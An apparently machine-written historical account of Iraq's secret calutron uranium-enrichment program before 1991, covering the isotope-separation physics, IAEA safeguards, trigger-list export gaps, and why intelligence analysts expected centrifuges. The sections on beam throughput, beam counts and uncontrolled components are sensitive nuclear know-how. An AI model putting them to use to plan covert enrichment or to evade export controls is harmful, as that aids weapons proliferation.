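# Iraq's pre-1991 electromagnetic enrichment program and why intelligence analysts missed it

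## Uranium enrichment and what nuclear monitors watched in the 1980s

Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment program was a secret attempt to make uranium for nuclear weapons with calutrons, machines that the United States had built during the Second World War and abandoned soon afterward. The program ran from 1982 until the Gulf War in early 1991, and foreign governments learned what it was only that summer. On 7 July 1991, as pressure grew for stronger sanctions, Iraqi officials gave international inspectors a list of the equipment and its locations. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that summer that US officials were now certain about the calutrons, which it described as old, expensive and energy-intensive technology. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, estimated that Iraq's whole nuclear program was worth perhaps $5 billion to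 $10 billion and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. They judged the failure to consider calutrons a major error by national intelligence agencies, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and independent experts alike.

Western governments had suspected for years that Iraq wanted enriched uranium. They had been looking for gas centrifuges.

### Why a uranium bomb needs enrichment

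Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms with the same chemistry but different weights. About 99.3 percent of it is uranium-238 and 0.72 percent is uranium-235. Only uranium-235 can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb. Uranium-238 mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, and natural uranium contains too much of it for an explosive reaction to start. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on fuel with 2 to 5 percent. Uranium with 20 percent or more is classed as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons normally use about 90 percent.

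The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium (HEU) as 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235, the approximate amount at which a bomb can no longer be ruled out, allowing for manufacturing losses. About 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium contain that much uranium-235, but a plant that leaves 0.2 percent uranium-235 in its waste would need closer to 5 tonnes. Raw material was no obstacle for Iraq, which turned out to have almost 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium.

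Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are hard to separate because their masses differ by little more than 1 percent. Most machines therefore shift the mixture only slightly at each pass. Engineers measure the shift with a separation factor, which is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched output divided by the same ratio in the waste. A factor of 1 means no separation. *Enrichment processes*, a 1983 survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives a factor of about 1.004 for a working stage of gaseous diffusion, so a diffusion plant needs more than 3,500 stages in a row to reach weapon grade. For a hypothetical centrifuge with a radius of 10 centimetres, turning 800 times a second, the ideal factor is 1.147.

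Inventors had proposed hundreds of ways of separating isotopes by then, and SIPRI counted ten that had earned serious development. Five matter for Iraq:

- Gaseous diffusion: pumps force uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound of uranium, through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly more often.
- Gas centrifuge: a rotor spins the same gas so fast that the heavier molecules crowd towards the wall.
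- Electromagnetic separation (EMIS): a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions inside a calutron, and the lighter isotope follows a tighter curve.
- Chemical exchange: uranium passes between two liquids, or between a liquid and a resin, in a reaction that slightly favours one isotope.
- Laser separation: finely tuned light excites or ionises uranium-235 and leaves uranium-238 alone.

A state can also skip enrichment and make plutonium. In a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which chemists then extract from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms. *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, estimates that a 30-megawatt (thermal) reactor makes about 10 kilograms a year.

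### Safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. The IAEA keeps accounts of the material, seals containers, runs cameras and sends inspectors to check the accounts against the actual stock. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969.

Inspectors working this way can find out whether declared material has gone missing, but not whether a government has material it never declared. Undeclared nuclear work violated a safeguards agreement, but the treaty gave the IAEA no "hunting license", in the words of the Office of Technology Assessment, to verify that there was none. The agency could demand a special inspection if it had grounds, but before the Gulf War it had never done so at an undeclared site. According to Davis and Kay, there is no record that any NPT member asked for such an inspection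 in Iraq or supplied data that called for one.

IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre outside Baghdad, twice a year. They saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne, who had worked in the IAEA's safeguards department and led one of the 1991 inspections, recalled in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraqi physicists built several generations of calutron hardware on the same site.

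Inspections were infrequent even for declared material. Iraq's reactor fuel contained about 48 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU), roughly three quarters of it in irradiated fuel. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumed that turning HEU in irradiated fuel into weapon parts would take one to three months, much less than the time between inspections. The agency also could not easily concentrate on countries it distrusted, because it was under political pressure to treat all states equally. In the early 1990s, it was still spending most of its safeguards budget on Japan, Germany and Canada.

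### Export controls

The NPT also forbids its members to supply equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making fissionable material unless that material comes under safeguards. The treaty does not define the phrase. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what it covered. The list they produced became known as the trigger list because exporting an item on it triggers safeguards.

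The IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (November 1990) contains the version in force when the Gulf War began. Its section on uranium separation describes centrifuges in great detail: rotor tubes between 75 and 400 millimetres across, the minimum strength of the steel, and power supplies with an output of 600 to 2,000 hertz. For gaseous diffusion, it specifies the size of the pores in the barrier. Jet nozzle and vortex units, which separate isotopes in a fast curving flow of gas, have one line each. The section has no entry for electromagnetic separation, or for chemical or laser methods.

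The order in which the committee added items partly explains this. It expanded the centrifuge entry in February 1984, citing a decade of technical progress, and added detail on diffusion equipment in February 1990. These revisions followed developments in the enrichment industry, which did not use calutrons, so the committee probably never had occasion to discuss them.

The trigger list had a further weakness, unrelated to calutrons. Its rules dealt with exports to states outside the NPT, but Iraq was a member and had already accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, at least on paper.

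Several industrial countries formed a separate body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in 1975 in response to India's nuclear test the year before. They agreed to restrain sales of reactors, reprocessing equipment, and centrifuge and diffusion systems, and complete plants became very difficult to buy. The group did not agree on controls for dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones, until 1992, so calutron builders could still buy parts on the open market. Davis and Kay noted that any research laboratory could buy all the materials, machine tools, vacuum components and electronics that the method requires.

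### National intelligence

Intelligence agencies had satellites, informants and trade records, so they did not depend on declarations or a list of parts. The Office of Technology Assessment considered the production of bomb material the easiest stage of a secret program to detect, because it takes large, specialised plants. But a photograph of a large building does not identify the process inside, so analysts look for indicators they associate with a particular route, such as an order for an unusual steel or a hall with a certain power supply. If they have dismissed a route, they are unlikely to have worked out its indicators, and its traces then look like ordinary industry or something else.

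After the war, inspectors still expected to find centrifuges. When the first inspection team assembled in May 1991, it had summaries of what national agencies knew. Thorne wrote that one of the team's first objectives was to trace a suspected centrifuge enrichment program.

The IAEA's directors had a policy of not dealing with intelligence services, and Davis and Kay thought the IAEA would probably have turned down intelligence if anyone had offered it. Its inspectors therefore inspected part of Tuwaitha twice a year without access to anything the intelligence services knew or suspected about the rest of the site.

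### Why analysts expected centrifuges

For two decades after 1945, enrichment in practice meant gaseous diffusion. Specialists assumed that only rich industrial countries could afford it, and they worried more about plutonium. In the 1960s, governments expected a large market for reactor fuel and paid for research into cheaper enrichment methods. By the early 1980s, Krass (1983) explained in *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, the results had brought enrichment within reach of smaller and poorer states. The SIPRI chapter on processes in the same book dismissed diffusion as a likely source of future proliferation, because a plant producing weapon-grade uranium would have to run for at least a year before its output settled, and building one would strain the economy of most countries.

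The centrifuge had none of these drawbacks. A cascade, a set of machines linked in stages, reaches steady operation within minutes or tens of minutes. It needs far less electricity than diffusion, and operators can rearrange it to make HEU. It is also small. Davis and Kay judged that a thousand or so machines, enough for several bombs a year, are relatively easy to conceal. The Office of Technology Assessment called the technology attractive for proliferation "in almost every respect".

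The other enrichment methods looked less promising. The US Department of Energy had spent almost $1 billion on one laser method between 1973 and 1990 and had produced only kilograms of uranium enriched to 1 percent. Chemical methods had reached the pilot-plant stage in Japan and France. Calutrons worked, but enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year could take up to several hundred of them, and they needed heavy maintenance and enormous amounts of electricity.

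According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company founded in 1971, lost centrifuge technology to theft in the 1970s. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors, took designs home to Pakistan, which then built a centrifuge plant outside safeguards despite strict export controls. India, Brazil and Japan also built Urenco-type machines. After Pakistan, investigators knew to look for a developing country with leaked European designs and agents buying special steel and precision machine tools in the West.

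Analysts expected Iraq to enrich uranium with centrifuges, and it was running a centrifuge program alongside the calutrons, with leaked Urenco-type designs and Western equipment for making rotors. The expectation was reasonable and partly correct, and the evidence for it gave analysts little reason to search for another route. After the calutrons were discovered, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (16 July 1991) gave the opposite advice, arguing that anyone wondering how a new nuclear state might build its bomb should study the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort, before modern weapons.

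### The Osirak bombing

Iraq had started with reactors. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha that Israel believed would make plutonium for weapons. Iraq's intentions for the reactor are still unknown. Its destruction cost Iraq $750 million in hard currency. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who appears to have headed the nuclear program, told inspectors that the government then switched from reactors to enrichment, partly because the investment would leave the country with useful industry and trained people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* gives another motive, saying that Iraq decided after the raid to depend less on foreign suppliers.

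Spending rose steeply, though nobody has a firm figure. The database entry *IAEA To Transfer Batch Of Enriched Iraqi Uranium To Russia* gives an average of $1.5 billion a year from 1982 to 1990. That totals more than $13 billion, well above the range Davis and Kay thought likely.

The claim that the raid caused the turn to enrichment rests largely on what Iraqi officials told inspectors, and those officials had a grievance against Israel to press. Some of Iraq's interest in enrichment may predate the raid. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) reports that an Iraqi engineer visited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1979 to ask how its staff had built an unusually large magnet. Gsponer, who worked there, concluded that Iraq had calutrons in mind. The colleague who answered the engineer's questions saw no particular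 significance in them, since the information was public.

### Outline, 1979 to 1991

- Spring 1979: An Iraqi engineer asks about the magnet at CERN.
- June 1981: Israel bombs the Osirak reactor.
- 1982: Scientists at Tuwaitha begin work on electromagnetic separation, with parallel efforts on centrifuges, gaseous diffusion, chemical enrichment and lasers.
- 1988: Iraq adopts a weapons plan that sets 1991 as the date for a first device.
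- January 1990: Engineers start installing calutrons at Tarmiya, a purpose-built plant 45 kilometres north of Baghdad, at a rate of about one a month.
- August 1990: Iraq invades Kuwait, then starts a crash program to turn its safeguarded HEU into a bomb. Foreign governments hear of this only after a defection in 1995, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*.
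- January to April 1991: Coalition aircraft bomb Tuwaitha and Tarmiya. On 3 April the UN Security Council orders Iraq to declare its weapons material and sets up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which assists the IAEA's nuclear inspections.
- May to July 1991: Inspections begin on 14 May, a defector describes a huge calutron project, and on 7 July Iraq declares its enrichment programs.

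## How electromagnetic separation works and why experts dismissed it

The machines that Iraqi engineers began installing at Tarmiya in 1990 were enlarged versions of the mass spectrometer, a laboratory instrument that sorts atoms by weight. Physicists used a mass spectrometer in 1940 to separate the first traces of uranium-235. Ernest Lawrence of the University of California scaled the instrument up during the Second World War and called the result a calutron, after the university and the cyclotron, his earlier particle accelerator.

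### The principle

The process has four steps:

1. The machine strips an electron from each uranium atom. The atom becomes an ion with a positive charge, so electric and magnetic fields can move it.
2. A high voltage pulls the ions into a beam and gives them all the same energy.
3. A magnetic field bends the beam into a circular path. At equal energy, a lighter ion follows a tighter circle.
4. After half a circle, the beam has split in two, and a separate pocket catches each isotope.

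The two beams end up very close together. The radius of an ion's path grows with the square root of its mass, so a mass difference of about 1.3 percent gives a difference in radius of only about 0.6 percent. The pockets sit a full diameter away from the source, which doubles the gap. In the wartime design, the distance between the beams is therefore

d = R × m/M

where R is the average radius of the path, m is the difference in mass between the isotopes and M is the mass of the ion. Erkman and colleagues work this out for a radius of 100 centimetres: 100 cm × 3/238 = 1.26 cm.

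That gap, about the width of a finger, keeps most of the uranium-238 out of the uranium-235 pocket. SIPRI estimated that one pass through a production calutron multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 20 to 40. At a factor of 30, the first pass enriches natural uranium to about 18 percent uranium-235 and the second to about 87 percent, a level that a diffusion plant needs thousands of stages to reach.

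### Why the method is slow

Ions of the same charge repel one another, so a dense beam spreads until the two isotopes overlap. Calutrons must therefore use low-density beams, which carry very little uranium.

A beam of 100 milliamperes delivers about 6 × 10¹⁷ ions a second, or about 21 grams of natural uranium a day, of which 0.15 grams is uranium-235. One beam therefore carries about 56 grams of uranium-235 a year. To collect 25 kilograms a year, the IAEA's significant quantity, a plant would need roughly 450 such beams running continuously without losses.

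Real machines lose much of the uranium. SIPRI put actual collection at about 100 milligrams a day for a typical wartime beam, even though that beam was stronger than 100 milliamperes. At that rate, a program would need nearly 700 beams instead of 450, and a single beam would take more than 400 years to collect a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. A calutron processes only 10 to 15 percent of the uranium fed into it. Most of the rest coats the inside, so workers have to stop the machine and recover the uranium chemically. Centrifuges and diffusion plants, by contrast, run continuously on a stream of gas.

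### Y-12

Experts had already dismissed the method once, before anyone built a plant. According to Berkeley Lab, the successor to Lawrence's laboratory, most physicists in 1941 doubted that electromagnetic separation would work in practice because they expected the repulsion between ions to ruin the beam. Lawrence's first tests showed that the beam held together better than they had feared, but the leaders of the Manhattan Project still expected plutonium reactors or gaseous diffusion to be more efficient in the end.

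The United States built the calutron plant because it could have calutrons soon, although it expected other methods to overtake them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training text *Electromagnetic Separation (Calutron) and Thermal Diffusion* (2008) explains that in mid-1942 "no reactor worked, and the calutron did." Nobody knew at the time whether a full-scale diffusion plant would ever work.

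The plant, Y-12 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium from late 1943 to the end of 1946. Of its 1,152 calutrons, 864 enriched natural uranium to about 15 percent, and 288 smaller ones enriched that product to weapon grade. According to *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek* (Albright and Hibbs, 1991), the project cost about $5 billion in 1990 dollars and employed nearly 25,000 people at its peak in 1945.

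In the first half of that year, Y-12 produced about 6 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a month, or roughly 5 grams per machine. Some of the feed came from the new diffusion plant next door, which still had little output. The Hiroshima bomb used Y-12's uranium.

By mid-1945, the diffusion plant had shown that it could enrich uranium more cheaply. Soon after the war, officials declared Y-12 obsolete and began to shut it down. They kept calutrons in two of the nine buildings and used them to purify isotopes for medicine, industry and research.

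### Declassification

The US government then published most of what it knew about the machines. According to Erkman and colleagues, it released a series of research reports between 1949 and 1952, and a larger collection of specialised reports from late 1955. But the Office of Technology Assessment says electromagnetic technology was declassified in 1961. It may mean a formal release of the whole field, since it gives the same date for aerodynamic methods and most of gaseous diffusion.

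One reason for publishing information about calutrons was that there was little to protect. Calutrons rely on the same physics as mass spectrometers, electron microscopes and particle accelerators, and university laboratories everywhere used similar magnets, pumps and power supplies. During the years of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology, officials also thought the information was harmless because they believed no country would ever use calutrons to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Albright and Hibbs report that the United States had concluded the machines were a dead end.

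Because officials thought nobody would choose calutrons, they published the reports and placed no export controls on specific calutron parts. Both decisions made calutrons easier to choose. By contrast, governments judged centrifuges dangerous and guarded both the designs and the parts.

An enrichment specialist told Albright and Hibbs that a "fair amount of art" in building and running calutrons had never become public, and that a newcomer would have to learn it by experience.

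### The verdict of the 1980s

By 1980, specialists thought of electromagnetic separation as a research tool. Lederer (1980), in *Isotopes*, a review from Lawrence's old laboratory, listed it among the methods commonly used to make small quantities of many isotopes for research. SIPRI's 1983 survey, written from an arms control perspective, likewise reported that specialists now considered the process suitable only for small quantities of very pure isotopes.

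Other countries' experience supported the experts who dismissed the method. Britain completed a large calutron at Harwell in 1950 but lost interest in bigger ones when its diffusion plant succeeded. The Soviet Union built a small electromagnetic plant in the Urals. In 1949, when the Soviet diffusion plant could enrich uranium to only 40 percent, a team under the physicist Lev Artsimovich ran that material through experimental separators for a month and produced 400 grams of weapon-grade uranium. After engineers fixed the diffusion plant at the end of 1950, the electromagnetic work lost priority. France and China also built large calutrons but relied on diffusion for bulk production.

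All of these countries, however, had a diffusion plant or were about to get one. Their experience showed that a state with a choice would drop calutrons, but not what a state would do if it could not buy a diffusion plant and had trouble obtaining centrifuges.

SIPRI explained in its survey that the United States would never have taken the calutron project so far without an overwhelming desire for a usable weapon before the war ended. A government secretly building a bomb may feel the same desire, though the explanation reads as a reason to dismiss Y-12 as a wartime anomaly. Elsewhere in the survey, SIPRI recalled that experts had written off chemical enrichment as recently as 1975 and had since changed their minds. It concluded that even very frustrating technical problems tend to get solved when the incentive is strong enough. It did not apply that lesson to calutrons, beyond remarking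 that modern technology might reduce their electricity use.

Some American government scientists did worry. Albright and Hibbs describe a 1982 report from Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, which suggested that a country with plenty of money, spare electricity and a large labour force might find calutrons attractive. The report listed 20 countries that had done research on them, mostly small-scale and civilian. Iraq was not on the list, though its scientists began their electromagnetic work at Tuwaitha that year.

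The warning was sound, but the list was a poor guide to which countries might try electromagnetic separation. It was based on past research, so it included mainly countries that had physics laboratories and published their work, and it would not include a secret program that had just begun. The warning's three conditions (money, spare power and labour) would have made a better filter. Few of the countries that governments suspected of wanting a bomb met all three, but Iraq, an oil exporter with idle generating capacity, probably did.

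### Efficiency and availability

The experts were right that calutrons are inefficient. The Office of Technology Assessment compared enrichment routes in separative work units (SWU), a standard measure of enrichment effort. The power column below is for a plant that produces 4,000 SWU a year, enough for about 20 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. The last column refers to the November 1990 trigger list.

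| Route | Electricity per SWU (kWh) | Stages to reach 90 percent | Power needed (kW) | Entry on the trigger list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas centrifuge | 100–200 | 40–90 | 50–100 | Yes |
| Chemical exchange (French process) | 600 | 5,000–8,000 | 300 | No |
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,500 | 3,500–4,000 | 1,200 | Yes |
| Calutron | 20,000–30,000 | 2–3 | 10,000–15,000 | No |

Calutrons use at least a hundred times as much electricity as centrifuges for the same work. The figure in the table comes from the wartime machines. SIPRI's estimate was lower, at 3,800 kilowatt-hours, but the Office considered that realistic only for much-improved designs. Even at SIPRI's figure, no electricity company would have bought calutrons to make reactor fuel.

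A weapons program can afford this much electricity. A plant drawing 10 to 15 megawatts all year uses roughly 90 to 130 million kilowatt-hours. At an assumed price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the annual bill would be $4 million to $7 million, which is trivial beside the billions Iraq spent on its nuclear program. The machines cost far more than the power. Albright and Hibbs put a typical calutron at over $1 million, so several hundred would cost several hundred million dollars, which a government determined to build a bomb could also afford.

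Secrecy and export controls made a modern centrifuge plant harder to buy. Specialists ranked enrichment methods by efficiency because the enrichment industry did, and most of their data came from the industry. But a secret program first needs machines it can obtain and keep running without outside help. Calutrons were the least efficient option, but they were a strong candidate by this standard.

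In a 1993 study, after the discovery in Iraq, the Office of Technology Assessment ranked enrichment methods separately by efficiency and by how easily a state could develop them. The second ranking covered the spread of know-how, access to components, ease of operation and the risk of detection. In the overall score, availability and ease of operation each counted twice as much as detectability. The Office added that the results depended heavily on the country, because a state with the right skills might weigh the factors very differently.

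### What modern controls changed

Experts in the 1980s also judged electromagnetic separation by old machines. They were right that nobody had made a major breakthrough in calutrons since the Manhattan Project. Erkman and colleagues agree that the physics allows improvements by a factor of two but no great leap. They add that several such improvements together had produced substantial progress, which an expert looking only for breakthroughs could miss.

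The most important gains came from outside the field. Calutrons work in batches, so they produce nothing while workers clean and restart them. In the 1940s, operators also adjusted them by hand around the clock. Davis and Kay found that Iraqi engineers had made the machines more precise and reliable by adding microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-assisted manufacturing controls. Together with some good engineering ideas, these changes shortened the breaks between runs and kept the systems working more than half the time. Davis and Kay considered the failure to allow for such gains an important reason intelligence analysts and outside experts had misjudged the method.

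The number of beams a plant needs depends as much on its machines' running time as on the strength of each beam. The figure of 450 beams calculated above is for machines that never stop. The plant needs 900 if they run half the time and 2,250 if they run a fifth of the time. A better control system can therefore reduce the number of beams needed by keeping the machines running longer, but Iraq had yet to prove this on an industrial scale. When the war began, one of the production machines at Tarmiya was available only 15 to 25 percent of the time, against a design figure of 55 percent.

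Ordinary industry had since solved other wartime problems. *If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can*, the July 1991 Los Angeles Times opinion article that recommended studying the Manhattan Project, pointed out that the high vacuums and giant pumps of 1945 had become commonplace in semiconductor and optics factories. Its author owned a 1958 book that described the equipment, the worst difficulties and how to overcome them. The article goes too far in saying that learning to build a calutron is not difficult. Scientists at US national laboratories doubted that Iraq could have made all the components by itself. The article also credited Iraq with far more enriched uranium than inspectors later found.

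The experts therefore have a partial defence. Calutrons were slow and hard to run, and Iraq had not used them to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb when the bombing stopped its work. The centrifuge remained the better machine for anyone who could get it. But an agency looking for secret weapons programs needed to know which routes could yield a bomb at a price some government would pay, even if they weren't the best, and Y-12 had shown in 1945 that calutrons could. Their reputation has only partly recovered. The NRC's 2008 text still notes that people regard calutrons as anachronistic, "erroneously some feel".

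### What a working plant would show

Calutrons are hard to hide once they run at full scale. Albright and Hibbs describe several signs that an observer could look for.

Electricity use is the most obvious sign of a calutron plant. The magnets and beams consume so much power that the building needs an unusually large supply for its floor area. Albright and Hibbs estimated that a plant making 50 kilograms of HEU a year would draw well over 50 megawatts, more per kilogram than the Office of Technology Assessment's figures imply. Nearly all of this energy turns into heat, so the plant needs large cooling systems, and infrared sensors may be able to detect the heat it releases.

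A calutron separates the isotopes so sharply that its uranium-238 pocket collects hardly any uranium-235. Particles of such strongly depleted uranium in dust or soil are a telltale sign of calutrons. A calutron plant also needs a large chemical works beside it to recover the uranium that misses the pockets.

Most of these signs appear only when the machines run. A plant under construction gives off no process heat, and its calutrons produce no depleted particles until they process uranium. Test runs on a few machines produce little of either. An observer can see halls, cooling equipment and a large electrical substation, but aluminium smelters and steelworks also need heavy power and cooling. Albright and Hibbs suggested that intelligence agencies missed the Iraqi program before the war partly because large-scale production had not begun.

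Tarmiya was bombed before it reached the stage at which its heat and waste would have been conspicuous. That explains the missing heat and particles better than it explains why analysts failed to recognize the buildings. The power supply has to be in place before the first full-scale run, and satellites can photograph it. An analyst who saw an oversized substation beside a windowless hall, with a chemical works next door, could have considered calutrons as a possible explanation, but only if that analyst still thought them plausible.

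## Why Iraq chose electromagnetic separation and how it stayed hidden

In the second half of 1981, within months of the Osirak raid, Iraqi scientists finished comparing enrichment methods. They ranked electromagnetic separation first and gaseous diffusion second. They thought the gas centrifuge, which foreign analysts later expected Iraq to use, was too difficult at the time. Albright (1997), in *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, reconstructed the decision from Iraqi documents, official declarations and interviews, some of them with Jafar, the head of the program.

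### Jafar and the order to build a bomb

Jafar's early career around particle accelerators had trained him on the kinds of equipment that calutrons use. According to Times Higher Education, he studied physics at Birmingham and moved to Imperial College London as a postdoctoral fellow in 1971. (Davis and Kay name Manchester instead of Birmingham, apparently by mistake.) Erkman and colleagues count 12 papers he published between 1967 and 1976 on research at the accelerators of Birmingham and CERN. He also knew whom to ask for advice, and Erkman and colleagues believe he sent the engineer who inquired about CERN's magnet in 1979.

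When Israel bombed the reactor, Jafar was in jail. He had complained about the arrest of another senior scientist, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. In his memoir, *Oppdraget* ("The Assignment"), he recalled being detained for 18 months, until he was summoned to Saddam Hussein's office in 1981. Saddam told him to build an atomic bomb, Fox News reported when the book came out.

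Jafar advised Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* quotes him as arguing, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." As a member, Iraq could let IAEA inspectors confirm that the Osiraq reactor was in ruins while its scientists worked on enrichment in secret.

Insiders disagree about whether Iraq's weapons effort began before the raid. Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who led the theoretical work on diffusion and left Iraq in 1994, wrote that Saddam had ordered a weapon as early as December 1979. Imad Khadduri, another scientist in the program, dates the effort from the raid. Reiter thinks Khadduri overstates the point, but Braut-Hegghammer, using new Iraqi sources, similarly concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before.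 Albright takes a middle view, that scientists were already studying enrichment before June 1981 and the leadership adopted it afterwards. Jafar told inspectors that the raid had been a good catalyst and that the program could not have gone ahead without it.

Hamza's testimony needs particular care, because he supplied more detail about the program than any other insider. Reiter reports that Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the minister who later ran the program, called him a "professional liar", and that Albright, who had written an article with him, decided he had begun to exaggerate. According to the history blog Musings on Iraq (2025), Khadduri attacked him for spreading stories that Saddam was close to having a bomb.

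The other witnesses had their own interests. According to Musings on Iraq's *Review Unrevealed Milestones in the Iraqi National Nuclear Program 1981-1991* (2024), Khadduri and two colleagues wrote a second book partly to answer two fellow scientists. Jafar was defending a method he had worked on for ten years.

### The case for calutrons

The scientists who made the 1981 comparison found many advantages in calutrons. The open literature described the method well, and the basic technical problems looked manageable. Iraqi workshops could make the main equipment for prototypes. Neither that equipment nor the design software appeared on international export control lists, so both would be easy to buy. The feed material was fairly simple to produce and handle. Each machine also worked independently, so a breakdown in one would not stop the others.

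Albright adds that calutrons suited Iraq's relatively inexperienced engineers. A calutron is a large stationary machine, whereas a centrifuge rotor spins faster than sound and can destroy itself if it is slightly out of balance.

The scientists also listed the method's drawbacks: a long research phase, high costs, heavy labour needs and wasted uranium. They hoped to save labour by using computers to run the production machines. Davis and Kay considered the method uniquely suited to Iraq because electricity was cheap there and the country's very large hydroelectric capacity stood idle much of the time.

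In late 1981 the government set up an Office of Studies and Development under Jafar to build plants that could each make 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. His engineers first separated uranium in a small calutron in January 1986. Jafar later said the program became top secret that year, when the work went beyond what the treaty allowed. According to Albright's sources, the decision to work in the utmost secrecy came much earlier, soon after the raid.

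### The other routes

Jafar's office never relied on calutrons alone, but it increasingly treated the other methods as support for them. A calutron produces far more HEU from slightly enriched uranium than from natural uranium, and the gaseous diffusion group was supposed to supply the slightly enriched material. Hamza remembered a more ambitious order for the group to make HEU itself and supply the calutrons only if they succeeded.

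The diffusion engineers developed a barrier that separated measurable amounts of uranium isotopes, but they failed to copy foreign compressors. In 1987 or 1988 the leadership turned to chemical enrichment as the source of feed, and all diffusion work ended in 1989. Managers had already reduced the laser project to a "watching brief" in 1987 and moved some of its key staff to the calutrons. In mid-1988 they also let a plan for a secret plutonium reactor lapse, which the Federation of American Scientists attributes to the higher priority of the calutrons.

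In August 1987 the diffusion group, under Mahdi Obeidi, moved from Tuwaitha to a site on the edge of Baghdad and took on centrifuge work. Inspectors attributed the move to personal conflict between Obeidi and Jafar and to the group's belief that the calutrons would fail. According to Hamza, Obeidi had instead boasted to Kamel that he could separate uranium by diffusion in the laboratory, failed when Kamel asked for proof, and blamed Jafar for giving him too little support. After the move, Obeidi answered to Kamel, whose contacts with German arms suppliers gave the group access to centrifuge experts.

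Historians and inspectors disagree about which enrichment method mattered most by the end. Reiter wrote that Iraq ultimately focused on centrifuges and that the calutron program was the smaller of the two. Davis and Kay called electromagnetic separation the linchpin of the whole nuclear program, and Albright judged it the most developed of Iraq's methods. The construction record supports the inspectors, since Iraq had built one industrial calutron plant and most of a second while it was still testing single centrifuges.

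### How well Iraq ran the program

Davis and Kay interviewed the Iraqi engineers at length and were impressed. They found that the engineers had asked and answered the relevant questions while building prototypes, and they thought the equipment met the highest standards. Staff at Tarmiya ordered spare parts through a computerised inventory with bar codes.

Iraqi records give a much poorer impression of the program. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), presenting her book *Unclear Physics*, described a meeting of the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission in April 1987. Jafar, visibly nervous, reported that the calutron team would not deliver on time the breakthrough it had promised Saddam two years earlier. Pilot trials still gave unreliable results, and the other methods had made little progress because the calutrons had taken their resources. One commissioner asked whether anyone would tell Saddam, but nobody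 did. The commissioners argued for hours, and senior participants later called it the tensest meeting of the program.

According to a document that inspectors seized, Iraq signed the main construction contract for Tarmiya in the same month. The larger prototypes at Tuwaitha did not begin to enrich uranium until the spring of 1988. Iraq therefore committed to an industrial plant about a year before it had a large working prototype of the machines for it.

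Braut-Hegghammer's explanation is that Saddam had concentrated power in his own hands and weakened the institutions that could have checked what scientists told him. The Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics* describes a seminar on the book in which she argued that state capacity played a crucial role in the outcome. She had earlier written of the program's "gross inefficiencies".

Albright read the monthly progress reports from Tuwaitha and Tarmiya for 1989 and 1990, which record unreliable ion sources, badly made vacuum parts and frequent breakdowns. He also found that inspectors in 1991 had misread the Iraqi engineers' figures for "availability". The inspectors first took the term to mean the share of time a machine worked at its design level. The engineers meant the share of each run in which a machine was collecting any uranium at all, and they did not count time between runs. The claim that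 Iraqi calutrons worked more than half the time is therefore much weaker than it sounds.

The monthly reports are better evidence of performance than the interviews. Engineers wrote them for their own superiors before the war, and had little reason to exaggerate the breakdowns if scientists were hiding failures from the leadership. Davis and Kay may still be right about the quality of the design. According to Albright and Hibbs, a young electrical engineer who defected in 1991 told American officials that the calutron effort "lacked depth" in skilled staff. A shortage of trained people could explain why well-designed machines ran badly.

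Jafar remained confident. He told inspectors in 1991 that Iraq's system was, or soon would be, better than the American calutron.

### Cost and staff

According to Reiter, the nuclear program had 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid. Davis and Kay estimated that by 1991 the whole effort had involved 7,000 scientists and cost $5 billion to $10 billion, which implies enormous growth. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, counts 10 major nuclear installations and more than 20 factories and state enterprises that made equipment and materials.

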